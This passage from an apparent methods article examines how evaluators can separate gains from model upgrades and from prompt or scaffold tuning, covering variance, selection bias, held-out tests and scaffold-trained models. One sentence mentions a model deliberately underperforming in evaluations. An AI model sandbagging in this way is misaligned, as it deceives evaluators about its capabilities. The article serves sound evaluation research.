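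Evaluators should plot the test score of each saved copy, not the highest score up to that point. Some copies will do worse than earlier ones, and dropping them would make the curve look smoother and higher than it was. In the chess experiment, one of the six programs added training puzzles that a model had solved correctly to its prompt as examples. This lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%.

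### Tasks, runs and people

How precisely such an experiment could measure an interaction of 10 points depends on three sources of chance: which tasks are in the test, how each run happens to go, and who wrote the prompts.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities nearly always want the wider accuracy, because they are worried about the capability in general rather than the exact tasks tested. Estimates of it are more uncertain, because a different selection of tasks might have given a different result.

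The four combinations share their tasks, so the evaluators can calculate the interaction separately for each task and then average. With n tasks and k attempts per task in each combination, the standard error of the average is

√[(B + W/k) / n]

B is the variance of the true interaction from task to task. W is the variance from repeated runs of the same task, summed over the four combinations. Suppose B is 0.16 and W is 0.48, which are reasonable values for tasks that a model either passes or fails. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is 8 points, so an interaction of 10 points could easily be chance. Five attempts at each task reduce the standard error to about 5 points, but with 100 tasks, more attempts can't bring it below 4 points. With only 25 tasks, it is about 10 points even with five attempts at each.

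Whether to add more tasks or more attempts per task depends on whether results vary more between tasks or between attempts at the same task. NIST gives an example of two tests on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the first, which has questions about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On the second, which tests whether models can tell if arguments are logically valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. Extra questions would help more with the first test, and extra attempts with the second. NIST recommends estimating both variances with a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression that gives each question its own difficulty. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also uses a simpler method, the bootstrap. It draws questions at random, with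 repeats, keeps all the attempts at a chosen question together, and uses the same draw for every scaffold. The spread of the results over 5,000 draws shows how much they depend on which questions were selected.

Neither method accounts for differences in skill among the people who wrote the prompts. If one team tuned the old prompts and another the new ones, any difference in their skill becomes part of the measured prompting effect, and adding tasks or attempts won't remove it. Suppose two other teams had spent six weeks on the new model and reached scores of 57 and 61. The prompting effect on the new model would then be 5 or 9 points instead of 12.

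Variation of this size seems realistic, because it occurs even when software writes the prompts. Lesort and colleagues compared six such programs, all starting from the same sentence and the same training puzzles. For Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the programs' average scores ranged from 27.0% to 33.9%. One program's results for this model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points over three searches, compared with 0.6 points when the researchers repeated the test with the original instruction.

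The best remedy is to randomly assign several teams to each model and have them tune prompts independently. Doing this for six weeks would be expensive, but two or three small teams could do it for the first few days, which would at least show how much their scores tend to differ. As a check, METR suggests having another team try afterwards to improve substantially on the first team's score. Evaluators who can do neither should say that their margin of error doesn't include the variation between prompt writers.

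### Records that evaluators already keep

Standard advice already covers much of the necessary record-keeping. The International Network asks evaluators to record each change to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results, along with the settings they discarded. It also asks them to label each run as debugging, development or final test, and to store the exact code version and the model version. If evaluators also recorded the date, hours worked and computing used for each entry, they could plot an effort curve from the log with hardly any extra work.

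AISI's protocol calls for a suitable baseline and a pilot study before the main experiment, and its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. Those attempts are also part of the effort, so a log that listed only the improvements would understate it. METR's guidelines require a short explanation of every failed run on the test set, which would show whether the new model failed with the old prompts because of a broken instruction or a lack of ability. METR also asks evaluators to try their whole procedure on a reference model with known abilities. If they used the previous model for this, they would have one of the missing combinations, the previous model with the new prompts.

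A team could still look at all the scores and then choose the definition of the gain it likes best. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, addresses this kind of problem with a six-phase procedure for planning and reporting evaluations. In the first three phases, the evaluators state their purpose, list their resources, choose their methods and analysis, and deposit the plan in a time-stamped archive. They then run pilots, collect and analyse the data, and write a report that explains every departure from the plan. For a split, the plan would name the test tasks, the rule for repairs, the dates for saving prompts, the planned effort on each model, and which definition of the gain will be the headline result. The report would list the actual effort beside the planned effort, so readers could see if, for example, a team had planned to spend two weeks on the new model but spent six.

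Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators who register a plan can still explore, trying things and following up whatever works, because registration only shows which decisions came first. They concede that their procedure suits neither purely exploratory work nor evaluations on very short deadlines, and an evaluator with a few days before a release may well be doing both. But the plan for a split can leave the tuning completely open and fix only the comparison that follows. Carro and colleagues also allow evaluators to keep a plan private by sharing it only with a review board or a trusted third party, which would suit a test whose tasks could help someone cause harm.

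## Where does the split fail when a safety team does the prompting?

An ordinary user of an image generator and a team testing for dangerous capabilities could produce the same four scores for different reasons. Economists usually assume that people bear the burden of their own adjustment, so a firm reorganises, or a user rewrites a prompt, only as long as the improvement seems worth the trouble. They also treat the machine and the people using it as separate inputs. A safety team wants the highest score it can get, may work much harder on one model than on another, and may include specialists in the task. The inputs may not be separate either, because a language model may write the prompts and the developer may have trained the tested model inside a particular scaffold. The four scores can still be calculated, but the model effect and the prompting effect no longer mean what they mean for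 ordinary users.

### When the tuning stops

In Jahani and colleagues' theory of user effort, people stop improving a prompt when the next improvement isn't worth the extra effort. Their prompts therefore reflect how they weigh effort against improvement. Someone who stops after ten prompts presumably didn't think an eleventh was worth writing.

A safety team stops working on its prompts when the deadline arrives, the computing budget runs out or nobody has another idea, rather than by weighing its effort against the score. The score may have been rising by several points a week when the team stopped, or not rising at all, and the final prompts don't show which.

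This difference affects how much prompting can contribute to the gain from a small upgrade. Write Q(θ, x) for the average score of a model with capacity θ and prompts x, where x covers everything the team can adjust, including the scaffold. The prompts cost c(x) in staff time and computing, and the team has a budget of B. Its best score is

V(θ) = max Q(θ, x), choosing x so that c(x) ≤ B

When θ rises slightly, the score changes directly, and it also changes because the team moves to new best prompts, x*:

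dV/dθ = ∂Q/∂θ + (∂Q/∂x)(dx*/dθ)

The first term is the model effect, the rate at which the score rises with capacity while the prompts stay the same. The second is the prompting effect, and it turns out to be zero. If the team has budget to spare, it has already made every small change that would raise the score, so ∂Q/∂x = 0. If it has spent everything, it can still move work from one part of the prompts to another, but it has already made every such move that helps. In symbols, ∂Q/∂x = λ(∂c/∂x), where λ (lambda) is what one more unit of budget would add to the score. Spending stays at B after the upgrade, so (∂c/∂x)(dx*/dθ) = 0, and the second term vanishes again. That leaves

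dV/dθ = ∂Q/∂θ

By the envelope theorem, if a team finds the best prompts within a fixed budget, a small model upgrade changes its best score by approximately the model effect alone. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the upgrade's size.

The result is different for a user who pays for effort. With x as the amount of effort, this user maximises Q − kx and stops where ∂Q/∂x = k, so the score changes by

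dQ/dθ = ∂Q/∂θ + k(dx*/dθ)

The envelope theorem still applies to the user's net benefit, quality minus the cost of effort, but researchers measure only quality, so their result includes an extra term from the change in effort. This term can be large. For the user in the earlier example who finds effort costly (k = 0.4), raising the generator's capacity from 0.50 to 0.51 raises quality by about 0.016, of which only 0.004 is the model effect. The rest comes from the user deciding to work harder. A team that put in the same effort before and after would gain only the 0.004.

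Prompting's share of the gain can be large for an ordinary user even when the upgrade is tiny, but for a team with a fixed budget it shrinks along with the upgrade. To see how quickly it shrinks for the team, suppose a full upgrade raises the best score by 20 points and shifts the ideal level of detail in the instructions by 10 units. Missing the ideal by d units lowers the score by 0.1 × d² points.

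| Size of upgrade | Total gain | Gain with old prompts | Added by retuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| One half | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Full | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Retuning adds 5% of the gain from the smallest upgrade and half of the gain from the largest.

A team's search also affects the interaction. If the team has found the best prompts for each model at the same budget, neither model can score higher with the other's prompts than with its own. The interaction is the sum of what each model loses when given the other's prompts, so it can't be negative. Choosing the best prompts for each model can therefore produce a positive interaction, which on its own isn't evidence that better models make good prompting more valuable. If the new model's prompts do beat the old model's prompts on the old model, as in the worked example of a capability evaluation, the team had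 not found the old model's best prompts.

### Large upgrades and new techniques

Real upgrades are rarely small, and there is no half-upgraded model to test the approximation on. Prompts and scaffolds also change in jumps. With a fixed list of scaffolds, each scaffold has its own score curve, and the best score is on the highest curve. A small upgrade moves the score along the current best curve, but a large one can make a different scaffold the best, and the formula doesn't predict how much better that scaffold will be.

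Answer format alone can reverse the sign of the model effect. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on questions that require combining facts from several documents. When the grader accepted only exact matches, the model with 32 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 8 billion. The larger model tended to answer in full sentences, such as "The Siberian Husky is larger than the Cirneco dell'Etna", when the grader expected only the name of the breed. Once the researchers accepted correct answers inside longer replies, the larger model scored higher. A team tuning prompts for the larger model would probably have fixed this with one line about format, and a simple replay would have attributed a large prompting effect to that line.

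The derivation also assumes that the team chooses from the same techniques before and after the upgrade, but people keep inventing better ones. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a program that improves scaffolds automatically. On GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants, it raised an agent's score from 53.0% to 62.0%, while the best earlier program in the comparison reached 54.6%. A team that used the earlier program on last year's model and *AutoSaddler* on this year's could measure a gain of about 7 points even if the two models were identical. The replay would show this only if the new scaffold also helped the old model, which would make it a general advance in elicitation rather than an adaptation to the new model.

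A model that underperforms on purpose breaks any split, because its scores no longer show what either the model or the prompts can achieve.

### Unequal effort

If the budget changes along with the model, the change in the best score has another first-order term:

dV = (∂Q/∂θ)dθ + λ dB

Here dB is the extra effort spent on the new model, and λ is the slope of the curve of score against effort. In the worked example, λ averaged about 1.5 points a week over the four extra weeks, which added 6 points. If the curve had been flat by then, the extra effort would have added no points.

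A safety team has good reasons to put more effort into prompting the newest model, since the release decision depends on it. That extra effort makes the measured gain too large. But a team with only a few days may reuse prompts suited to the previous model with hardly any changes, which probably makes the measured gain too small. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the team worked, and readers can't tell that from two published scores.

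METR described both kinds of imbalance in its 2024 study of elicitation. It developed most of its techniques on GPT-4 agents and largely transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. It acknowledged that GPT-3.5 Turbo might have done better with the same amount of attention, in which case the study overestimated the gap between the two models. Because METR used that gap as a unit for measuring gains from elicitation, overestimating it would also make those gains look too small.

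METR also spent only a day or two improving the prompts for the base version of GPT-4, before OpenAI's post-training. It thought more work would probably have raised the base model's poor score and reduced the large gain it attributed to post-training. These admissions let a reader work out which way each comparison is likely to be wrong. METR also found that two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own simplest agent with the same model. So an unsuitable scaffold can lower one model's score even if a team works equally hard on both models.

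### Expertise in the prompt

A specialist can put part of the solution into a prompt. For example, someone who has watched a model fail at one step of a laboratory procedure might add a sentence explaining how to do that step. The model's next score measures what the specialist and the model can do together.

An experiment with GEPA, a program that has a language model rewrite prompts, is a clear example. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write small programs for a specialised AMD chip, revising each one up to ten times, and measured how fully the programs used the chip's capacity for parallel arithmetic. The average was 4.25%, and it rose to 16.33% when the researchers also supplied relevant passages from technical manuals. The GEPA version used the error message from a failed program to look up the relevant part of a manual, and a language model then added the lesson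 to the prompt. With a single prompt produced this way, GPT-4o reached 26.85% without access to the manuals during the test.

The experiment added the expertise of the people who wrote the manuals to the prompt, without changing GPT-4o itself. An evaluator who saw only the final score could easily overestimate what GPT-4o knew about the chip.

Expert prompts can also hide progress between models. Suppose an old model completes a task 20% of the time with ordinary prompts and a new model completes it 55%. A specialist's hint about the hardest step raises these figures to 60% and 65%. The gain is 35 points without the hint and only 5 with it, because the new model can usually work out that step without help. A team that always includes the hint would measure the 5-point gain correctly but miss the 35-point gain for people who lack the specialist's knowledge.

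Economists can roughly adjust for skilled labour by using wages, because skilled workers usually earn more. But a specialist's salary doesn't measure how many steps of the answer they put into the prompt. A team can find out more by removing the specialist's sentences and running both models again. This gives another table of four scores, one for each model with and without the specialist's expertise.

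A helpful hint doesn't always have to come from an expert, though. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-processing task on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 because it left out a necessary filter ("harness" is another word for scaffold). It scored 1.0 with written guidance from Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller and weaker model. Guidance that Opus had written itself prescribed the same steps and worked equally well. Opus could evidently do the missing step and only needed to be told to.

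### Prompts that models write

GEPA searches for prompts much as a human team does. It starts with a simple prompt, runs it on a few training tasks and records the results, including any error messages. A language model reads this record, identifies what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It keeps every prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, even if its average score is mediocre, and picks one of them at random to improve next. The search ends after a fixed number of runs.

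Agrawal and colleagues define the goal as achieving the highest expected score on new tasks using at most B runs. This is the fixed-budget problem from the envelope derivation, with effort measured in runs instead of staff time. An evaluator could therefore give two models the same number of runs, whereas equal effort is hard to ensure with human teams.

They also ran prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B on GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger model, without changing them. These are the average scores on six benchmarks:

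| | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| Prompts tuned for Qwen3 8B | 54.9 | 62.0 |
| Prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 mini | not reported | 65.2 |

If we treat the switch from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 mini as an upgrade, the score rises by 10.4 points when each model uses prompts tuned for it. Switching models but keeping Qwen's prompts gives 7.2 of those points, and retuning the prompts for GPT-4.1 mini adds the other 3.2, or 31%. So prompting can matter for a large upgrade even when a program does all the tuning. But these models come from different companies, which may make retuning matter more than it would between models from the same company.

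The search also doesn't always find the best prompt. On HoVer, a benchmark for checking claims against several documents, GPT-4.1 mini scored 54.7% with the prompts GEPA found for Qwen, a weaker model, and 51.7% with the prompts GEPA found for GPT-4.1 mini itself. If that difference isn't chance, GEPA missed a better prompt for GPT-4.1 mini.

Other programs rewrite the whole scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, had each model improve its own. The model attempts a set of tasks, the system groups the failures by cause, and the same model then proposes small changes to the scaffold. The system keeps a change only if it improves results on at least one of two groups of tasks and doesn't worsen them on the other. The model sees records of its failures from only one group. On the other group, these were the success rates in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

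| | Minimal scaffold | Scaffold the model improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% | 61.9% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% | 57.1% |

All three models' scores rose considerably. GLM-5's lead over Qwen stayed at 19 points, but its 2.4-point lead over MiniMax became a 4.8-point deficit. The system used both groups of tasks to decide which changes to keep, so neither was a true test set and the exact figures are probably too high.

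Some of what such programs achieve may come from making more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scaffold design with simpler methods, giving each the same budget of five rounds, with three models on an updated version of the same benchmark. The models averaged 68.2% with the starting scaffold, 72.3% when they made five attempts and chose the best themselves, and 67.4% after five rounds of scaffold revision. When both methods could use the tests that check the answers, repeated attempts reached 82.0%. Scaffold revision reached 79.0%, even when scored on the best of its five attempts.

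This seems to conflict with *Self-Harness*, but the two studies used different models and starting scaffolds. The models in the later study started out solving 68.2% of the tasks, compared with at most 43% in the table above, so they may have had less room to improve. Wang and colleagues also found that automatic design worked well on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games, where revising the scaffold for each game did 80% better than retrying with a fixed one. An evaluator who splits a gain after giving the new model an automatically improved scaffold should therefore allow the old model as many attempts as the search for that scaffold used. Otherwise, the gain will include the benefit of trying more often.

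### Do these gains belong to the model?

Suppose a new model rewrites its own scaffold and then scores 15 points higher. In a replay with the old scaffold, the gain would count as a prompting effect, although nobody wrote a prompt. There is a good case for crediting the model instead, because anyone with access to the model and the program could get the same improvement without being skilled at prompting. And if the new scaffold only makes the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do sometimes, the model had the ability from the start.

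Kim and colleagues tested this last point by giving agents up to 128 attempts at each task. A scaffold that raises the success rate on a single attempt may be making occasional successes more reliable, or it may bring new tasks within reach. On LawBench, a test about criminal charges, an improved scaffold raised the single-attempt score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, by 25.1 points. But 21.0 of those points came from tasks the model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts with its old scaffold. When a task counted as solved after one success in 64 attempts, the improved scaffold raised the score by only 3 points.

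With the same scaffold, this small model beat GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version run in the original scaffold, by 16 points on single attempts but trailed it by 4 points with 64 attempts. Depending on how many attempts count, an evaluator could conclude that a good scaffold more than makes up for a smaller model or that it falls slightly short.

Some scaffold changes let an agent complete tasks it couldn't before. One question required finding the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold's second search repeated the question, and the agent never found the relevant page in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the name found in the first search, and the agent answered correctly 122 times. If we credit this gain to the model, on the grounds that it already had the ability and the original scaffold blocked it, we would have to credit the model with almost any gain from a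 better scaffold, and the split would no longer separate anything.

There are also reasons not to credit the gain to the model. The program needs graded practice tasks, and somebody has to write those and pay for the runs. Wang and colleagues found in their comparison that revising the scaffold without the answer tests brought no average improvement. The model being tested also may not be the one rewriting the scaffold. Claude Opus 5 wrote the scaffolds for much weaker models in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, so the improved scores could include some of Claude's knowledge.

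Lin and colleagues separated these two roles by having seven models write improvements and measuring how much other models benefited. Which model wrote the improvements made little difference. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points, and the smallest model was the best writer on one of them. Which model used the improvements mattered more. On a software repair benchmark, the medium-strength Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points. The weaker Qwen3-32B gained at most 4.4, partly because it often failed to open the written guidance, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained at most 2.6, perhaps because it had less room to improve. Automatic tuning would therefore widen the measured gap between the two Qwen models and narrow the gap between Qwen3-235B and Opus.

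Evaluators should decide what to hold fixed. In the GEPA comparison, the model effect is 7.2 points if they fix the prompts, and 10.4 points if they fix the tuning program and its budget, because the program then finds prompts for each model. The 10.4-point figure is the better guide for someone who expects users to have such programs, provided the evaluators say which program they used. When a model tunes its own scaffold, replacing the model also changes which model writes the scaffold, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this complication is usually small.

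Part of such a gain may also carry over to other models. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a program improved a scaffold for LongCat-2.0 on three programming tasks. The improved scaffold raised LongCat-2.0's score by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. It also raised GPT-5.5's score by 0.03. People can get that 0.03 gain without using LongCat-2.0, so it makes little sense to call it part of LongCat-2.0's ability.

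### Models trained inside a scaffold

The split also assumes that an evaluator can replace the scaffold without changing the model. This is possible, but some developers now train a model inside a particular scaffold. An OpenAI employee quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) confirmed that the company trains its Codex models this way. In Turing Post's *Quick answer*, a member of the Codex team explained that training with the product's tools makes the model familiar with them by the time it is released. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could gain an advantage by developing Claude and its Claude Code scaffold together.

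A model trained this way may learn habits that work only in its own scaffold. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), it may produce commands that another scaffold can't parse, or make mistakes when the history of its work appears in a different order. It may also rely on the scaffold's reminders about when to reflect and when to stop, and plan badly without them.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) measured how much of the benefit of training carries over. The researchers trained one copy of a model in a simple scaffold called ZeroClaw and another copy in three scaffolds, then tested both on everyday assistant tasks:

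| | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| Trained in ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| Trained in all three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw raised the score by 13.5 points in ZeroClaw but only 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. An outside evaluator who used Codex would have measured about a third of the improvement that the developer saw in ZeroClaw. The proportional gains are much closer, at 42%, 29% and 38%, so the apparent advantage of the familiar scaffold depends heavily on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. The last row is clearer evidence, since the score in Codex was nearly twice as high after training in all three scaffolds as after training in ZeroClaw alone.

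Joint training makes the two missing combinations harder to interpret. Running the new model in the old scaffold shows what happens if someone swaps the model today, but not what the developer would have achieved by training the new model in the old scaffold. That second result is closer to what an economist would want to know about how much the model and the scaffold each contribute. Measuring it would require another training run, which would be extremely expensive for a leading model.

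Training in several scaffolds should reduce the problem. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) built many small scaffolds from interchangeable parts for this purpose, because finished products such as Codex are hard to vary one part at a time. Some leading models also seem to work well outside their developers' scaffolds. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's default scaffolds, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found that neither product gave its model a longer time horizon. But Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark. An evaluator can't assume either result for a new model, so it is worth running at least a sample of the tasks in the developer's scaffold as well as the evaluator's own.

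## Can tuning prompts make a model look more capable than it is?

Tuned prompts can make a model look more capable than it is, because they may suit the test tasks by luck or contain hints that don't help elsewhere. With 100 tasks, luck can easily add 5 points to the score. Too little elicitation can understate the model's capability by much more.

### The best of 20 equal prompts

Suppose a model passes 50% of all tasks of a certain kind with each of 20 prompts. A team tries all 20 prompts on the same 100 tasks. Each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average. A team that reports its highest score would then overstate the model's pass rate by about 9 points on average, even though no prompt is better than any other.

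The expected excess is

κ × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard error of one score and ρ is the correlation between two prompts' errors. κ is the expected highest value among as many draws from a standard normal distribution as there are prompts. For 20 prompts it is 1.87, so with independent errors the excess is 1.87 × 5 = 9.3 points.

The errors are rarely independent, because the prompts share the same tasks. If the 100 tasks happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together and no prompt gains an advantage. With a correlation of 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the excess falls to 4.7 points. In this example, two prompts with that correlation produce different outcomes on 12 or 13 of the 100 tasks, which is realistic for similar prompts. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), rewriting an instruction changed whether the answer was right on roughly 3–20%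 of questions.

This table gives the expected excess in points for a correlation of 0.75:

| Prompts tried | 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 400 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Using few tasks inflates the score more than trying many prompts. Increasing the number of prompts from 20 to 100 raises the excess by about a third, while cutting the number of tasks from 100 to 25 doubles it.

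Suppose an older model also passes 50% of such tasks, but the team tested it with a single prompt. The new model will seem about 5 points better, although the two are equally capable. If the team splits this gain using scores from the tuning tasks, the extra points will appear mainly where the new model runs with its own prompts, so the split will show a prompting effect and a positive interaction that don't exist. Choosing each model's prompt from the same number of candidates would remove most of the false gain, because both scores would be too high by a similar amount.

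Running the winning prompt again on the same 100 tasks removes the luck of a particular run, but the prompt may still happen to suit those tasks. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that choosing a prompt and measuring it on the same data causes bias, whether or not the model has learned anything from the data. The bias can therefore arise even though tuning a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged.

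### Measured excesses

Hu and Tang had Qwen language models improve their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, a program scored them on a fixed set of questions, and the best rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher. Hu and Tang then tested the final instruction on 600 other questions. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on the 600. When it had 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

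Some of these loops showed gains that weren't real. In the first four runs that started from an already good instruction, loops with 16 questions showed average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two kinds of task. On the 600 other questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one kind of task and didn't change on the other.

In other cases, a real gain looked larger than it was. When GEPA, the prompt-tuning program from the previous section, used 16 questions to choose prompts for question classification, the measured gain was 38.8 points, but the gain on new questions was 19.2. (GEPA's published gains were measured on separate test sets, so this problem doesn't affect them.) All these experiments used short questions and fairly small models. Agents' results vary more from run to run, so their gains would probably be overstated by more for the same number of tasks.

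One gain can also be much less trustworthy than another of the same size. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) used two programs to tune a DeepSeek model's prompts on mathematics problems, and each program reported a gain of 6.0 points. SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model, made 20 comparisons on 50 problems. In a simulation where none of its edits helped, the best edit still typically seemed to add 6.2 points. On new problems, SkillOpt's gain was 0.4 points. GEPA compared only three prompts on 100 problems, and its typical false gain in the simulation was 1.9 points. About 4.4 points of GEPA's gain held up on new problems.

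Even a gain that looks too large to be luck can disappear on new tasks. With a Qwen model, SkillOpt raised the score on questions about several documents by 15.6 points on the tasks used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on new ones.

Choosing the best of many complete systems has the same effect. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 software problems. They estimated that selection alone inflated the top score, 79.2%, by 0.9 points. That is small, but 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller.

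### How many prompts did the team try?

Readers can't estimate the excess from a published score unless they know how many attempts the team discarded. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and published only the best. In its simulation, testing 20 versions raised the highest rating by about 50 points.

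One remedy is to report the score as a function of the tuning budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to do this with the results that researchers already have. If someone has tried B randomly chosen settings, the expected best of n such settings is

Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here v runs over the observed scores, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of them at or below v. The difference in brackets is the probability that the best of n draws is exactly v. When Dodge and colleagues applied this method to two text classifiers, the simpler one did better for budgets of up to 10 settings and the more complex one did better for larger budgets. A researcher who reported only the best result of each would have missed this.

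Tang, Lee and colleagues pointed out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the formula gives biased estimates, and they proposed an unbiased formula. For example, if the only two scores are 40 and 60, the best score from the two settings is 60, but the original formula gives 55 because it allows the same setting to be drawn twice.

Neither version removes the luck in the scores themselves. For 20 equally good prompts, a curve based on the tuning tasks would still rise with every prompt tried, and a reader could mistake the rise for evidence that more elicitation was working. The formula also assumes that settings are chosen at random, but people tuning prompts learn from each failure. Effort curves based on separate test tasks, described earlier, avoid both problems.

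### Fresh test sets and how they wear out

On 100 new tasks, the prompt that scored 59% would be expected to score 50%, which is its true success rate. But new tasks are hard to find. Tests of dangerous capabilities often need realistic environments and specialists to design and check them, and a single task can take many hours of expert work.

Suppose a team has only 50 tasks and holds out 15 for the final test. If the true success rate is 50%, the held-out score has a standard error of 13 points. If the team instead compared 20 prompts on all 50 tasks and reported the best score, that score would be 6.6 points too high on average, assuming a correlation of 0.75 between the prompts' scores. But its typical total error, including both this bias and random variation, would be only about 9 points. The held-out score is right on average but typically less accurate in a single evaluation. With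 so few tasks, there is a good case for reporting both scores.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how little such a small test can settle. They divided the 89 tasks of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for improving a scaffold, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Three models averaged 63.2% on the test tasks with both the original scaffold and the revised one. Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting. However, when they improved and tested the scaffold on all 89 tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose by only 2.1 points. The revisions may therefore have helped little even on the tasks used to develop them, and 34 tasks are too few to rule out a small gain on new ones.

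Each use of a test set also makes it less reliable if people act on the result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated two sets of 10,000 records, one for training and one for checking. Each record had 10,000 random characteristics and a random label, so no rule could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. They kept characteristics that happened to correlate with the labels in both sets, then combined 500 of them into one rule. The rule was over 63% accurate on the checking set.

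Choosing the best of 20 unrelated rules would have added less than 1 point on a set that large. The excess reached 13 points because the researchers used the checking set to choose every ingredient, and hundreds of small coincidences added up. A prompt built from many small fixes, each kept because it raised the score on the test tasks, could inflate the score in the same way.

Dwork and colleagues put a program between the analyst and the checking set. If a result from the training data roughly holds there, the program only confirms it. Otherwise, it gives a deliberately imprecise answer, so the analyst learns little about the particular records. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a similar rule for competitions, under which organizers publish a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. With k submissions and n test examples, the error is at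 most roughly proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3), on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is useful for a test with a million examples, but for 100 submissions and 100 tasks the expression is 0.36, or 36 percentage points, so it guarantees almost nothing.

These are worst cases, and Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in data from a real competition that used an ordinary leaderboard. For capability evaluations, the more practical protection is to run the final test rarely and keep its transcripts from the people who will write the next prompts. Otherwise, the prompts for each new model will reflect more experience with the same tasks, and scores will rise even if the models don't improve.

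Statistical methods can help when evaluators have only a small set of tasks. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw random samples of the tasks, find the top scorer in each sample and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on all the tasks. They scale this excess to the full number of tasks and subtract it from the top score. The same calculation should work for a fixed list of prompts. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a set of fresh tasks in half, using one half to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them. Neither method can correct for the effect of a prompt writer having already read the tasks.

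### Luck, benchmark hints and real ability

Tuning can raise a score in three ways: by selecting a prompt that scored well by chance, by fitting the prompt to one benchmark, and by bringing out an ability the model already had. In a cybersecurity test, for example, a prompt might mention the folder where the benchmark's designers usually hide the flag. This would help on every task in that benchmark, including new ones, but wouldn't help someone attack a real network. An instruction to check whether each command had worked could help in both the benchmark and a real attack.

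Testing the same prompt on other tasks separates the three:

| Source of the gain | New tasks from the same benchmark | Tasks from an independent source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luck in selection | disappears | disappears |
| Hints about the benchmark | remains | disappears |
| Ability brought out | remains | remains |

Suppose tuning raises a score by 12 points on the development set, 7 on new tasks from the same benchmark, and 4 on tasks that another group designed to test the same skill. Then about 5 points came from luck or from hints about individual tasks, 3 from hints about the benchmark, and 4 from ability. This breakdown is approximate because the independent tasks may be harder or leave less room for improvement.

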